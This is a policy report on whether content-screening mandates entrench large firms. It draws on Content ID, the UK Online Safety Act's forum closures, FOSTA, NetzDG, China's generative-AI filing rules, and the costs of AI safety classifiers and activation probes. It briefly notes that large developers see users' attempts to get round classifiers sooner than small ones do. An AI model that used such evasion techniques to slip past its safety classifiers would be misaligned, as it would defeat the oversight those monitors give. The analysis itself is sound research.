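One of YouTube's advantages is that it can share revenue with rightsholders. If a user sets a holiday video to a hit song, YouTube can usually leave it online and pass advertising money to the label. A rival that rents a filter can identify the same song, but without a licence and a way to share revenue, it may have to block the video, which gives the video's maker a reason to use YouTube instead. Ikezoye told the Commission that most of Audible Magic's customers did not broadly earn money from users' videos. Rightsholders also benefit from YouTube's system. Google's *Continuing to create value while fighting piracy*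 reports that half of the music industry's YouTube revenue in 2016 came from fan videos claimed through Content ID.

YouTube can also influence what other platforms must do. Husovec and Quintais (2021), in *Too Small to Matter?*, argue that large platforms saw their tools as a competitive advantage because rightsholders could demand similar tools from companies such as SoundCloud. Article 17 strengthened that demand by measuring platforms against "high industry standards". Content ID could match uploads in real time only from March 2021, three months before the deadline for national laws. Wolters Kluwer questioned whether it would be proportionate to expect the same of small platforms. Husovec and Quintais also thought YouTube was unlikely to license its system to competitors, since that would give away its advantage.

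YouTube also restricts who can use Content ID. In 2025, only 7,626 rightsholders had access, and the 4,454 who used it accounted for more than 99 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube. Nearly 300,000 others used a public form to request removals. YouTube defends the limit by saying that one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against NASA's own channel. The danger is real, but the limit also lets YouTube decide which rightsholders get automatic protection. Smaller rightsholders often have to pay an intermediary to make claims for them.

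YouTube sends disputes to the claimant first. If its own staff spent five minutes on each of the 12.8 million disputes in 2025, the work would take more than a million hours, or a year's work for about 600 full-time employees. A small platform could try the same arrangement, but rightsholders have less reason to respond promptly to disputes on a site that earns them nothing.

A filter with an independent owner spreads some of this power. Audible Magic charges platforms but not rightsholders, and more than 140,000 rightsholders had registered works with it by 2019. A new platform can pay for access to the whole database without approaching each rightsholder. But rightsholders prefer to register with a supplier that many platforms use, and platforms prefer a supplier with many registered works, so a few suppliers may end up with most of the market. Gann and Abecassis warned of the opposite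 problem, that rightsholders would keep separate databases and a platform would have to pay to search each one. In their example, five databases would raise the start-up's bill from €240,000 a month to €1.2 million.

A supplier of filtering tools can also gain from a mandate. CopyBuzz accused Audible Magic of lobbying for a law that would require tools like its own. If the accusation is true, Audible Magic was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. Google and Facebook, however, campaigned against the directive, though they already had filters.

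### Whether AI screening has an equivalent

The closest parallel is in AI-generated music. Udio, whose model generates songs, partners with Audible Magic to fingerprint its tracks and check them for infringement. A competing start-up would need a similar collection of reference recordings, which better classifiers could not replace. If a large AI developer owned the only good collection, it could refuse access or raise the price.

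Unlike copyright filtering, screening for nudity or encouragement of self-harm requires a classifier to judge new images and sentences, so matching them against known files is little help. Rightsholders don't have to cooperate, and developers can already download some classifiers for free. The owner of a good classifier therefore has less power to exclude competitors than the owner of a reference database.

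Large AI developers may have a different advantage in their records of attempted misuse. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will see new ways of getting round a classifier sooner than a start-up will, and can use them to train the next version. This may raise the standard smaller firms have to match. Sharing examples of these attacks would reduce the advantage, much as a common reference database does for music.

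A large AI developer couldn't gain a revenue advantage like YouTube's where the output itself is illegal. No developer can license a sexual image of someone who hasn't consented, so the largest and smallest firms must both block it. For copyrighted music, however, a developer with licences from the major record companies could let users generate songs that a start-up without them would have to block.

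## What content moderation duties did to small services

Unlike the EU's copyright directive, the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has no lighter regime for new platforms, and it has no minimum size. It covers search engines, pornography sites and most services where users can see what other users post, if they target the UK or have a significant number of users there. The communications regulator Ofcom, which enforces the Act, estimates in *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* that more than 100,000 services are in scope. They include dating apps, online games, Wikipedia and forums that volunteers run in their spare time. The government expected about 25,000 of the providers to be British and 80 per cent of those to have fewer than ten employees, according to Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*

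The government chose this breadth deliberately. DSIT's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the technology department's impact assessment, estimated the net cost to business at £280 million a year. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's review (RPC, 2024), the assessment also explained why exempting small and micro businesses would compromise the policy. Some of the most dangerous forums, such as those that encourage suicide, are small.

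### What a volunteer has to do

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the operator of a hamster owners' forum with a few hundred members and two unpaid moderators would have had to assess in writing, by 16 March 2025, how likely members were to encounter illegal content there. Every provider, whatever its size, had to consider 17 categories of priority illegal content, from terrorism to the proceeds of crime, and then other offences, according to the law firm Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK's Online Safety Act #1*. The operator judges each risk from who uses the forum and what they can do on it. Private messages, for example, make grooming easier because moderators don't see them. If children were likely to visit, the operator would also have had to assess material harmful to them, such as posts promoting eating disorders, by 24 July 2025.

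The operator must then reduce the risks and remove illegal posts. Ofcom's codes of practice list suitable measures, and a provider that adopts the relevant ones counts as complying. A low-risk forum mainly needs someone in charge of safety, clear rules, a way to complain and a moderator who removes illegal posts quickly. Ofcom reserves most automated screening for larger or riskier services. Since 30 September 2026, for example, it has recommended that certain higher-risk services use hash-matching to check uploads for known intimate images, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Hash-matching works on images much as Content ID's fingerprints work on music.

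The hamster forum probably needs no screening software, but its operator has to read enough of the rules to be sure. Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, an article for Cambridge's Bennett School, describes trying the process with Ofcom's own tools and finding links that led in circles, 84 pages of guidance on risk assessment and a 33-page record-keeping template. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the operator of Lobsters, a technology forum, counted 250 pages of law and more than 3,000 pages of guidance. Ofcom expected the cost for small sites to be negligible or in the "small thousands at most".

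If no company runs a forum, the Act treats the individual who controls it as the provider. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Unlike the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images, the Act has no lower cap for small firms, so a forum that collects £3,000 a year in donations faces the same maximum as a company with revenue of £180 million. Ofcom has to act proportionately, which makes a fine on that scale barely conceivable for a hamster forum, but £18 million is still the figure an operator finds when looking up the penalty.

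### What 125 services told Ofcom

For Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026), a research firm questioned staff responsible for online safety at 125 services between 2 February and 3 April. It also conducted ten long interviews.

| Answer | Share | Of which services |
|---|---|---|
| The Act is expensive to implement | 58% | All |
| The requirements are difficult to understand | 46% | All |
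| Favourable towards the Act | 47% | All |
| Unfavourable towards the Act | 35% | All |
| Made changes because of the Act | 44% | All |
| High or very high costs, depending on the type of cost | 33–36% | Those that made changes |
| Lawyers, policy staff and executives spent substantial time on it | 51% | Those that made changes |
| Technical staff spent substantial time on it | 49% | Those that made changes |
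| Content moderators spent substantial time on it | 38% | Those that made changes |

Firms with 250 or more employees were particularly positive. Much of the hostility came from micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), from companies headquartered in North America, and from services that carried pornography or knew that users had encountered illegal or harmful material. This fits the critics' argument, but the overall percentages are a poor guide to small services. Ofcom required more than 25 services in each of four size bands, so micro businesses made up at most about 40 per cent of the sample, and it did not weight the answers to correct for this.

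A hypothetical example shows how much the share of micro businesses in a sample could matter. Suppose 75 per cent of micro businesses and 50 per cent of other firms find the Act expensive. If micro businesses made up 30 per cent of the sample, the survey would produce a figure of 57.5 per cent, close to Ofcom's. If they made up 80 per cent of the population, the true figure would be 70 per cent.

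The survey also missed the operators with the most reason to complain. The researchers found respondents through job titles on LinkedIn, which is unlikely to reach someone who runs a forum in their spare time. Services that had already closed or left the UK could not take part. Ofcom itself warns that organisations less compliant with the Act may have declined.

The cost figures come from roughly 55 services that had made changes, so a third of those services is fewer than 20 firms. Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey questionnaire* defined a "very high" cost as one that threatened the organisation's long-term viability, but the published summary combines "very high" with "high". The summary reports that costs were highest at pornography services and those with known exposure to harm, and gives no breakdown by size. The survey therefore supports the claim that small firms like the Act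 less, but it does not show that they paid more in proportion to their revenue.

One of the businesses interviewed spent $30,000 to $50,000 connecting outside services to its platform and $5,000 to $10,000 a month running them, or $90,000 to $170,000 in the first year. Another paid for legal advice. A third moved its user forum to Facebook because it felt it could not afford the extra moderation. A small retailer in *Organisations’ approaches to preventing harm online*, government-published research, spent only £50 a month moderating product reviews. A service's costs seem to depend at least as much on what it hosts as on how many people it employs.

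### Twenty-two closed forums

When the illegal-content duties took effect in March 2025, The Telegraph's *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws* (2025) reported that dozens of small forums had closed or blocked British users. In September, Gilbert reported that 22 forums had shut down, citing a tally by the technology lawyer Neil Brown. The two reports are compatible because The Telegraph's figure includes sites that only blocked British users. No later count seems to exist.

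Twenty-two is less than 0.1 per cent of the 25,000 British providers. The true number is probably higher, since a volunteer can close a forum without telling anyone, and no tally can include forums that people decided not to start. One closure can also affect many communities. Microcosm, a forum-hosting service that announced its closure in December 2024, hosted a few hundred communities, according to Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. It had about 275,000 users a month, according to *Online Safety Act*, a list of closures from the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group.

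However, several closures did not last. The Hamster Forum returned after two months, and London Fixed Gear and Single-Speed, a large cycling forum on Microcosm, is also back online. Lobsters never carried out its plan to block UK visitors, although the Open Rights Group lists it as shutting down.

Many operators found something short of closure:

- Lemmy.zip, a discussion site with about 260 daily users, blocked UK visitors, as did the code-hosting site repo.or.cz.
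- Forums for the Ada programming language and the chat program mIRC switched off private messages. The community website for Charlbury, a town in Oxfordshire, dropped its debate forum and kept the rest.
- The Chaos Engine, another forum, set up an invitation-only replacement and a group on Discord, a large chat platform. The Green Living Forum directed its members to another independent forum.

Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* concluded that the UK wanted only the largest companies' forums to remain, and the Open Rights Group argued that the Act was pushing people from safe services into Facebook. But in the known cases, some members went to Facebook or Discord and others to small forums, and nobody has measured how many went to each.

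### Visitors who went to the sites that ignored the law

The closest we have to a measured effect on market shares comes from pornography sites, which the Act has required to run effective age checks since late July 2025. The Washington Post examined the 90 pornography sites with the most UK visitors and found 14 that did not check ages. All 14 gained traffic, while sites that complied lost it, as Ha (2025) reports in *UK age check law seems to be hurting sites that comply*. Pornhub, the best-known site, said in October 2025 that its UK traffic had fallen by 77 per cent. These figures exaggerate the losses, because people who use a virtual private network to hide their location no longer count as British visitors. But that would not explain why the 14 sites without age checks gained traffic.

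Age checks differ from output screening in that they drive away people who don't want to identify themselves, but the result still complicates both sides' arguments about AI. The market leader lost business, which critics of mandates would not expect, and careful firms lost business to careless ones, which a mandate is supposed to prevent. Software costs had little to do with these losses. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) found that the checks were not prohibitively expensive, but that lost visitors had reduced revenue at many sites. An image generator that blocks nudity could similarly lose far more from departing customers than it spends on its classifier.

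Weak enforcement made evasion profitable. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai 2026). Four of the offending sites had blocked UK users, and three were operating unchanged. Two weeks earlier, Ofcom had told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths 2026), that recovering money from overseas sites with no UK assets is particularly difficult. A volunteer in Oxfordshire, whose name, address and bank account Ofcom can find, therefore has more reason to worry than the owner of an anonymous site abroad.

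Services often left the UK when enforcement had an effect. Ofcom closed four investigations into file-sharing sites after they blocked UK users, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), while two other file-sharing services adopted hash-matching for child abuse images. In August 2026, after Ofcom examined sites hosting material on suicide, self-harm and graphic violence, seven blocked the UK and only two introduced age checks, as Howse (2026) reports in *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny*. Those departures are arguably successes for the Act, and a study of competition should not group them with the hamster forum.

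### FOSTA and NetzDG

In an earlier US case, services cut back what they offered to avoid liability. FOSTA, enacted in April 2018, made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and weakened sites' immunity from lawsuits over users' posts. Two days after the Senate passed the bill, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its whole US personals section, including the many advertisements that had nothing to do with prostitution. It said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services.

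By March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence, according to the US Government Accountability Office. So the risk of liability had changed what Craigslist offered long before there was much enforcement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that two large sex-advertising platforms stopped operating within two weeks of Congress acting. But the loss of Backpage, the most prominent such site, can't be attributed to FOSTA, because federal agents seized it in a case under older laws.

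Craigslist had few employees but was the leading site of its kind, so FOSTA is weak evidence that liability drives out small firms. It is better evidence that a cautious firm will give up legal business to avoid liability. Distinguishing illegal advertisements from legal ones would have been expensive, so Craigslist dropped the whole category. An AI developer in the same position might stop its model from generating realistic people at all. A larger rival with a better classifier could keep the feature and win the customers who need it, which would entrench the larger firm even if no competitor closed.

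Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, exempted small services. From January 2018 it applied in full to commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. These networks had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, or risk a fine of up to €50 million. The law required removal rather than screening, but complying was still expensive. Facebook reported that 65 people processed the 886 complaints it received through its NetzDG form in the first half of 2018, or about 14 complaints each. Even if most of those people also had other work, few small networks could have kept such a team on call.

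German hobby forums therefore did not have to write NetzDG assessments or risk NetzDG fines. That is an advantage over the British approach, although no study appears to have measured whether it helped small networks grow. The threshold also left gaps. German authorities did not fine Telegram until 2022, although extremists used its public channels while it presented itself as a messaging service outside the law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has its own exemptions for small firms, has since replaced most of NetzDG.

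### Fear of the law and the price of software

The British forums that reversed course are the best clue that perceived legal risk had deterred them. The Hamster Forum had reopened by May 2025, although the Act had not changed since March and moderation software had not become noticeably cheaper. The operator of Lobsters still thought a hobby site could not comply, but now considered the risk low enough to wait until Ofcom made a direct threat. The operator of the London cycling forum was also worried about money, expecting legal compliance to cost tens of thousands of pounds, against a few hundred a month in donations. The forum's closure notice said that a disproportionate personal liability would remain even then.

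For these operators, legal uncertainty and personal liability seem to have mattered more than the cost of screening, which most of them did not need. A small AI developer that offers an image generator to the public will probably need a classifier, so it will have to pay for software as well as legal costs. But start-up founders, unlike volunteers, usually have a limited company to protect them, and investors and some prospect of profit give them a reason to accept risk.

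The strongest parallel is therefore with hobbyists, such as someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it free for a few hundred people. The EU's AI Act can treat an individual as a provider even if the system is free. If such people withdraw, the largest developers gain few paying customers. The long-term loss could be greater, because some hobby projects grow into companies, but the British evidence is too recent to show how often that happens.

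A small developer that rented a classifier would still carry the legal risk. In September 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Pornhub's owner had done enough checking before it adopted an age-check process that relies on signals from Apple. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom's guidance leaves the service responsible even when another company carries out the check. Ofcom has published a list of questions for services to ask their suppliers about testing, performance and ways round the checks. A large firm can give that job to a procurement department, but a two-person start-up that rents a nudity classifier would have to assess the supplier's test results itself, and would answer to the regulator if they weren't good enough.

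Clearer rules could reduce this burden without exempting anyone. Smith points out that the Act requires Ofcom's codes to be detailed enough for providers to understand what the measures involve in practice. Ofcom has sometimes let a service correct its safeguards instead of opening a formal investigation, as it did with the file-sharing service Transfer.it. A small AI developer might benefit more from a short list of measures that count as compliance, with a chance to fix mistakes before any fine, than from a free classifier.

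## China's screening rules for generative AI

A Chinese start-up that offers a chatbot to the public needs keyword lists, classifiers and test results, and it usually has to satisfy a regulator before launch. China has applied these rules to AI developers of every size since 2023, which makes it the closest existing test of whether a screening mandate keeps small firms out.

### The Interim Measures and the filing procedure

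China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translated in the AGORA archive of AI laws, took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover any organisation or individual that offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. That includes firms that sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Research and internal company use are exempt.

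Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and are legally responsible as producers of what their models generate. When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. An earlier draft required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy.

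A provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also complete a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots and image generators. The requirement depends on what the service does and who can use it, regardless of its revenue or number of users.

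The Measures give little detail on how filing works. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A firm first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public product, it then submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts so that they, or contractors, can test the model before launch. If the officials aren't satisfied with the model's answers, the firm adjusts the model and tries again.

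Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. It seems to for public products, because officials can hold a service back until they approve of its behaviour. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a firm cannot really fail, but that some may repeat this process for a long time. For a small developer, a long delay comes close to the blocked release that Perault and Ramaswamy feared more than compliance costs.

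The Measures refer to other laws for most penalties and let authorities suspend a service in serious cases. A suspension would affect only one of Alibaba's many products, but it could put a start-up out of business.

### What the standard requires

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out how firms can show that a service is safe. It lists 31 risks, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight concern content that violates socialist values, such as incitement to subversion, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

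Screening starts with the training data. A firm may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and it must filter everything else before training. Once the service is running, the firm must check what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The standard has separate rules for models that run on a user's own device.

To test the model, the firm builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out all 31 risks. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software judges its answers to at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every risk. The firm has to score the answers before any filter is applied, so it can't pass by adding a good output classifier to a badly trained model. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model may therefore have to do its own safety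 training.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one bank and no more than 5 per cent of those in the other, which covers permitted questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A firm therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

The standard is formally voluntary, and the figures for keywords and question banks appear in an appendix "for reference". Firms run the tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, reports that almost none did, according to industry insiders. Ignoring the standard would still be risky, because regulators use it as a baseline for filings and then run their own tests.

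Provincial officials may expect more than the written minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that they often demand higher scores than the draft rules did. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. NetEase has a commercial interest in making compliance look demanding, but a start-up that cannot afford a second round of testing may follow the advice anyway.

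### What grows with the service and what does not

Most of the standard's numerical requirements are the same for a start-up as for Alibaba.

| Requirement | Minimum | What increases the work |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 terms, updated weekly | Very little |
| Output test bank | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | More languages and types of content |
| Refusal test banks | Two banks of 500, updated monthly | More languages and types of content |
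| Classifiers | Cover all 31 risks | Building: very little; running: more requests |
| Training data checks | 4,000 items by hand for each type of content, and 10% of all data by software | More training data |
| Safety reassessment | After each important update | More frequent updates |
| Monitoring staff | In proportion to the service | More users |

Suppose a person needs five minutes to write a test question and two minutes to judge an answer (both times are invented). Writing 3,000 questions for the three banks takes 250 hours, and judging a minimum sample of 1,600 answers takes another 53, so one person needs about two months to do both. If the firm follows NetEase's upper figure and writes 10,000 output questions instead of 2,000, the total rises to about 970 hours, or six months.

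A ten-person start-up would notice that cost but could probably survive it. The updates are a greater burden, because the firm has to keep making them no matter how few customers it has. It can buy some of this work from a compliance company, as a small video platform can rent a copyright filter, but for political speech it has to rely on domestic suppliers.

Documenting training data may be harder than testing. A developer must keep licences, contracts or collection records for the data, and a large company is more likely to have staff who already do this. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that these requirements are hard to enforce, which probably helps careless firms more than careful ones.

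### Months of waiting and rewards for filing

Filing typically takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 records by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Other provinces may be slower. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter China, warns that processing times are not guaranteed and that a full filing can take several months if the model needs repeated testing.

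Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what a filing costs, but dozens of Chinese cities pay firms to file. Qian found one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000). Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

A start-up that spends 400,000 yuan a month and can't launch for five months uses up 2 million yuan while it waits. The larger rewards would more than cover that, while the smallest would cover little more than a month. The start-up would still need enough cash to last until the end of the process, and large companies can collect the rewards too. But the mandate, combined with the rewards, may have lowered entry costs for some small firms instead of raising them.

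Local governments also offer help. Beijing has four "service stations" that explain the rules and check applications for free, according to 千龙网's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026), a local news site's report of a July press conference. A city official said the stations had greatly reduced the time and cost of filing. Beijing plans to let them approve simpler registrations and to evaluate them each year partly on how many products they register. This would give the stations a reason to approve products, although the city would spot-check their work.

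### Who filed, and what the totals leave out

In 2025, 446 services completed a filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total for February 2026 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the total for June comes from the business newspaper 第一财经's report on the regulator's announcement, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's own notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The last column shows products that use an already filed model and go through a lighter registration.

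| Date | Services filed, total | Products registered, total |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Private companies account for most of the models and products in Qian's records, which run to November 2025. The records include Alibaba, the education company TAL and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State-owned companies, universities and hospitals appear less often and mostly build specialised tools, such as CivilGPT, a model filed by Tongji University's engineers. More than 80 per cent of the models and products came from five provinces, which are among the richest and most generous with subsidies.

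Filings have since become slightly less concentrated in Beijing. The city held 30 per cent of the national total in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). By late October, its 325 filings, reported in 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), made up about 26 per cent.

None of these breakdowns sorts filers by size, so they don't show how many were start-ups. The totals also don't equal the number of competitors, because one company can file several services, as the state-linked technology group Inspur did with seven models. A new version of a filed model usually isn't counted separately. The totals are cumulative and may include services that have closed or never launched.

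The registry also leaves out firms that gave up, and the CAC does not publish unsuccessful or abandoned applications. In May 2024 the news site 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing. Some of the rest may never have been intended for the public, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions.

MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. Over the same period, the CAC's totals rose by only 240 filings and 163 registrations. Many of the new companies may sell only to businesses, have no product yet, or operate without permission. The 55,000 figure shows that founders were still willing to enter the industry, but not that small firms could reach the public market.

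There is even less evidence on market shares, and no published series appears to show how shares of the domestic market changed after the Measures took effect. 张 and 陈 (2026) found in a brokerage report, *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, that by 7 April 2026 Chinese models had been used more than American ones for five weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models. Because this finding compares countries, it can't show whether large Chinese developers gained on small ones.

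The brokerage report also describes Chinese developers selling at close to cost to win market share. Such a price war favours firms that can afford losses. If small developers did lose ground in China, their larger rivals' low prices could explain it as well as the filing rules could.

### Calling a model that has already been filed

A start-up that wants to sell a homework tutor can fine-tune an open-weight model on school exercises, but it then normally needs a full filing, with data records, question banks and government tests. It can usually register with the local regulator instead if it sends pupils' questions to a filed model through an API and adjusts the answers only through written instructions.

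Registration is simpler than full filing but not automatic. The start-up is still responsible for its own content controls, complaints procedure and labels, and must display the name and number of the filed model. The boundary between registration and full filing is not entirely clear. Sabio lists a firm that installs an open-weight model on its own machines under full filing, while Qian groups firms that install such a model unmodified with those that call one through an API. The CAC's notice refers to calling a filed model through an API "or other means", so the answer may depend on the local office.

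The burden therefore falls heavily on firms that adapt models, as David Sacks feared American assessments would. A firm that fine-tuned a separate public model for each of fifty clients might need many filings, but a firm that wrote fifty sets of instructions for a model already filed could use the lighter track.

Registrations have grown faster than filings. They made up 43 per cent of new entries in 2025, 51 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, and 63 per cent in September and October. Subsidies encourage this shift. The Beijing development zone 北京经开区 requires firms claiming a subsidy for using AI models to prove that the model service has been filed. Shanghai's economic commission, 上海市经济信息化委, offers vouchers towards the cost of calling another company's model.

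A firm that takes the lighter track depends on its supplier for price, quality and continued access. That supplier may also be a competitor, because Alibaba and ByteDance sell models and also build AI into their own shopping, office and video apps. Such dependence can extend even to Apple. 陈, 张 and colleagues (2026) report in *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* that Apple's Chinese AI service completed its own filing in July 2026, and that Alibaba said its Qwen model would be built into the service.

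But most small firms would probably rent a model even without the rule, because renting is quick and costs far less than training one. The number of deployments also jumped about three months after the developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which suggests that a good, cheap model encouraged many of them. And a filed model need not come from one of the largest companies. If dozens of suppliers compete at close to cost, a start-up can leave one that raises its price, though it must retest its product and may have to update its registration.

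The two-track system probably makes app developers more dependent on model suppliers, mainly by discouraging fine-tuning. A start-up that would have built a better tutoring app by fine-tuning an open-weight model may settle for writing instructions for another company's model. Consumers would still see many competing apps, but fewer firms would learn to build models, so fewer could one day challenge the suppliers.

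### The companies that drafted the standard

The standard lists 41 drafting organisations, more than half of them companies. The companies include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and NetEase, which sells compliance advice, as well as younger developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and ModelBest. ByteDance and Tencent are absent. The drafters were therefore not simply the largest firms, although firms that had yet to enter the market could hardly take part.

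The standard's text gives limited support to the charge that its drafters wrote it to exclude rivals. In April 2024 Alibaba argued for looser control of training data and more reliance on restricting output. That would suit a large platform with moderation systems, but the final standard requires firms to filter all their training data. A technical document of February 2024 required providers that build on another company's model to use a filed one. That clause would have guaranteed demand for the models of firms that filed early, but neither the May 2024 draft of the standard nor the final version includes it.

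Drafters knew the rules early. The standard was final on 25 April 2025, but outsiders could not read it until 30 June, four months before it took effect. Two related standards, on labelling data and on training data, were also final in April, and CSET (2025) had found no public copy of either by 19 December. A developer that takes part in standards work can therefore start preparing months before a start-up can read the text.

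### How far the Chinese evidence goes

China's experience rules out the most pessimistic prediction, that a broad screening mandate would leave only a few giant companies. Hundreds of services completed the procedure each year, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai became serious competitors to much older firms while the mandate was in force. MiniMax and Z.ai have since listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The mandate could still have reduced the number of entrants or slowed their growth, as a milder prediction holds. The rules covered every public provider in mainland China at once, so there are no similar exempt firms to compare them with.

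Chinese developers also lead the world in open-weight models, but this is weak evidence of the Measures' effects because the Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A developer can build its reputation through downloads and foreign customers, and Bit Wise suggested that some firms might launch abroad while waiting for approval at home.

Limits on foreign competition could also hide a cost to small firms. The Measures let the authorities block foreign services that break the rules, and a product built on an unfiled overseas model generally cannot use the lighter track. Chinese start-ups therefore faced fewer of the world's strongest developers at home. In an open market, the same mandate might have driven out more of them, because they would have had to pay for compliance while competing with American laboratories.

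Enforcement also complicates the comparison. CSET doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter parts while its companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. Firms may be able to hide non-compliant training data, according to an anonymous technology worker quoted by Bit Wise. But a national campaign in 2026 targeted failure to file, and Beijing removed 57 apps in the first phase of its own campaign against AI abuses. The burden could be light on average but heavy for a particular start-up in a strict province.

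Some firms have left the consumer market. 01.AI, one of the standard's drafters, moved from consumer products to business services from early 2025, and now builds those services mainly on DeepSeek's models. Filing rules may have contributed, since Bit Wise had predicted that stricter requirements for consumer products would push developers towards business customers. But 01.AI made the change just as DeepSeek's success raised the performance other developers had to match, and a company that could no longer match the best models would have had good reason to stop building its own under any rules.

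A European start-up should find it easier to comply, because the EU ban covers far less content than China's rules and requires no approval before launch. But few European cities are likely to pay a start-up hundreds of thousands of dollars for complying, and the start-up would have to compete with the largest American developers from its first day.

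## What screening costs an AI developer, and which firms it would push out

A start-up that has to screen its output can build a screening system or rent one. Building one for a long list of harms could cost about $2 million in the first year, while renting a text filter for ten million replies costs about $3,000. The effect on small firms therefore depends heavily on how much of the required screening a rented filter can do.

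### Computation for each request

Screening has a running cost in computation, which has fallen quickly at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that this overhead and the extra refusals made the system less practical to deploy. Anthropic then put a very cheap check in front of the expensive classifier, so that the classifier examines only the exchanges the check flags. The new system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running the Claude Opus 4.0 model. Amodei's figure of close to 5 per cent for some models falls between the two. All three percentages exclude the cost of the staff who build and test the classifiers.

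Developers can screen cheaply with a probe, a tiny classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes Google DeepMind's probes, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. Their best probes were about as accurate as that second model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the second model only when the probe's result was uncertain worked better than using the second model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. That would add about 2 per cent to the cost of a service if full checking doubled it. They tested the probes on users' requests about cyberattacks, not on the model's answers, so output screening may cost somewhat more.

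Only the firm that runs a model can use a probe on it, because a start-up that rents the model through an API has no access to its internal activations. A start-up that runs an open-weight model can train its own probe, but this takes skill. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and that training on long texts cost more than ten times as much.

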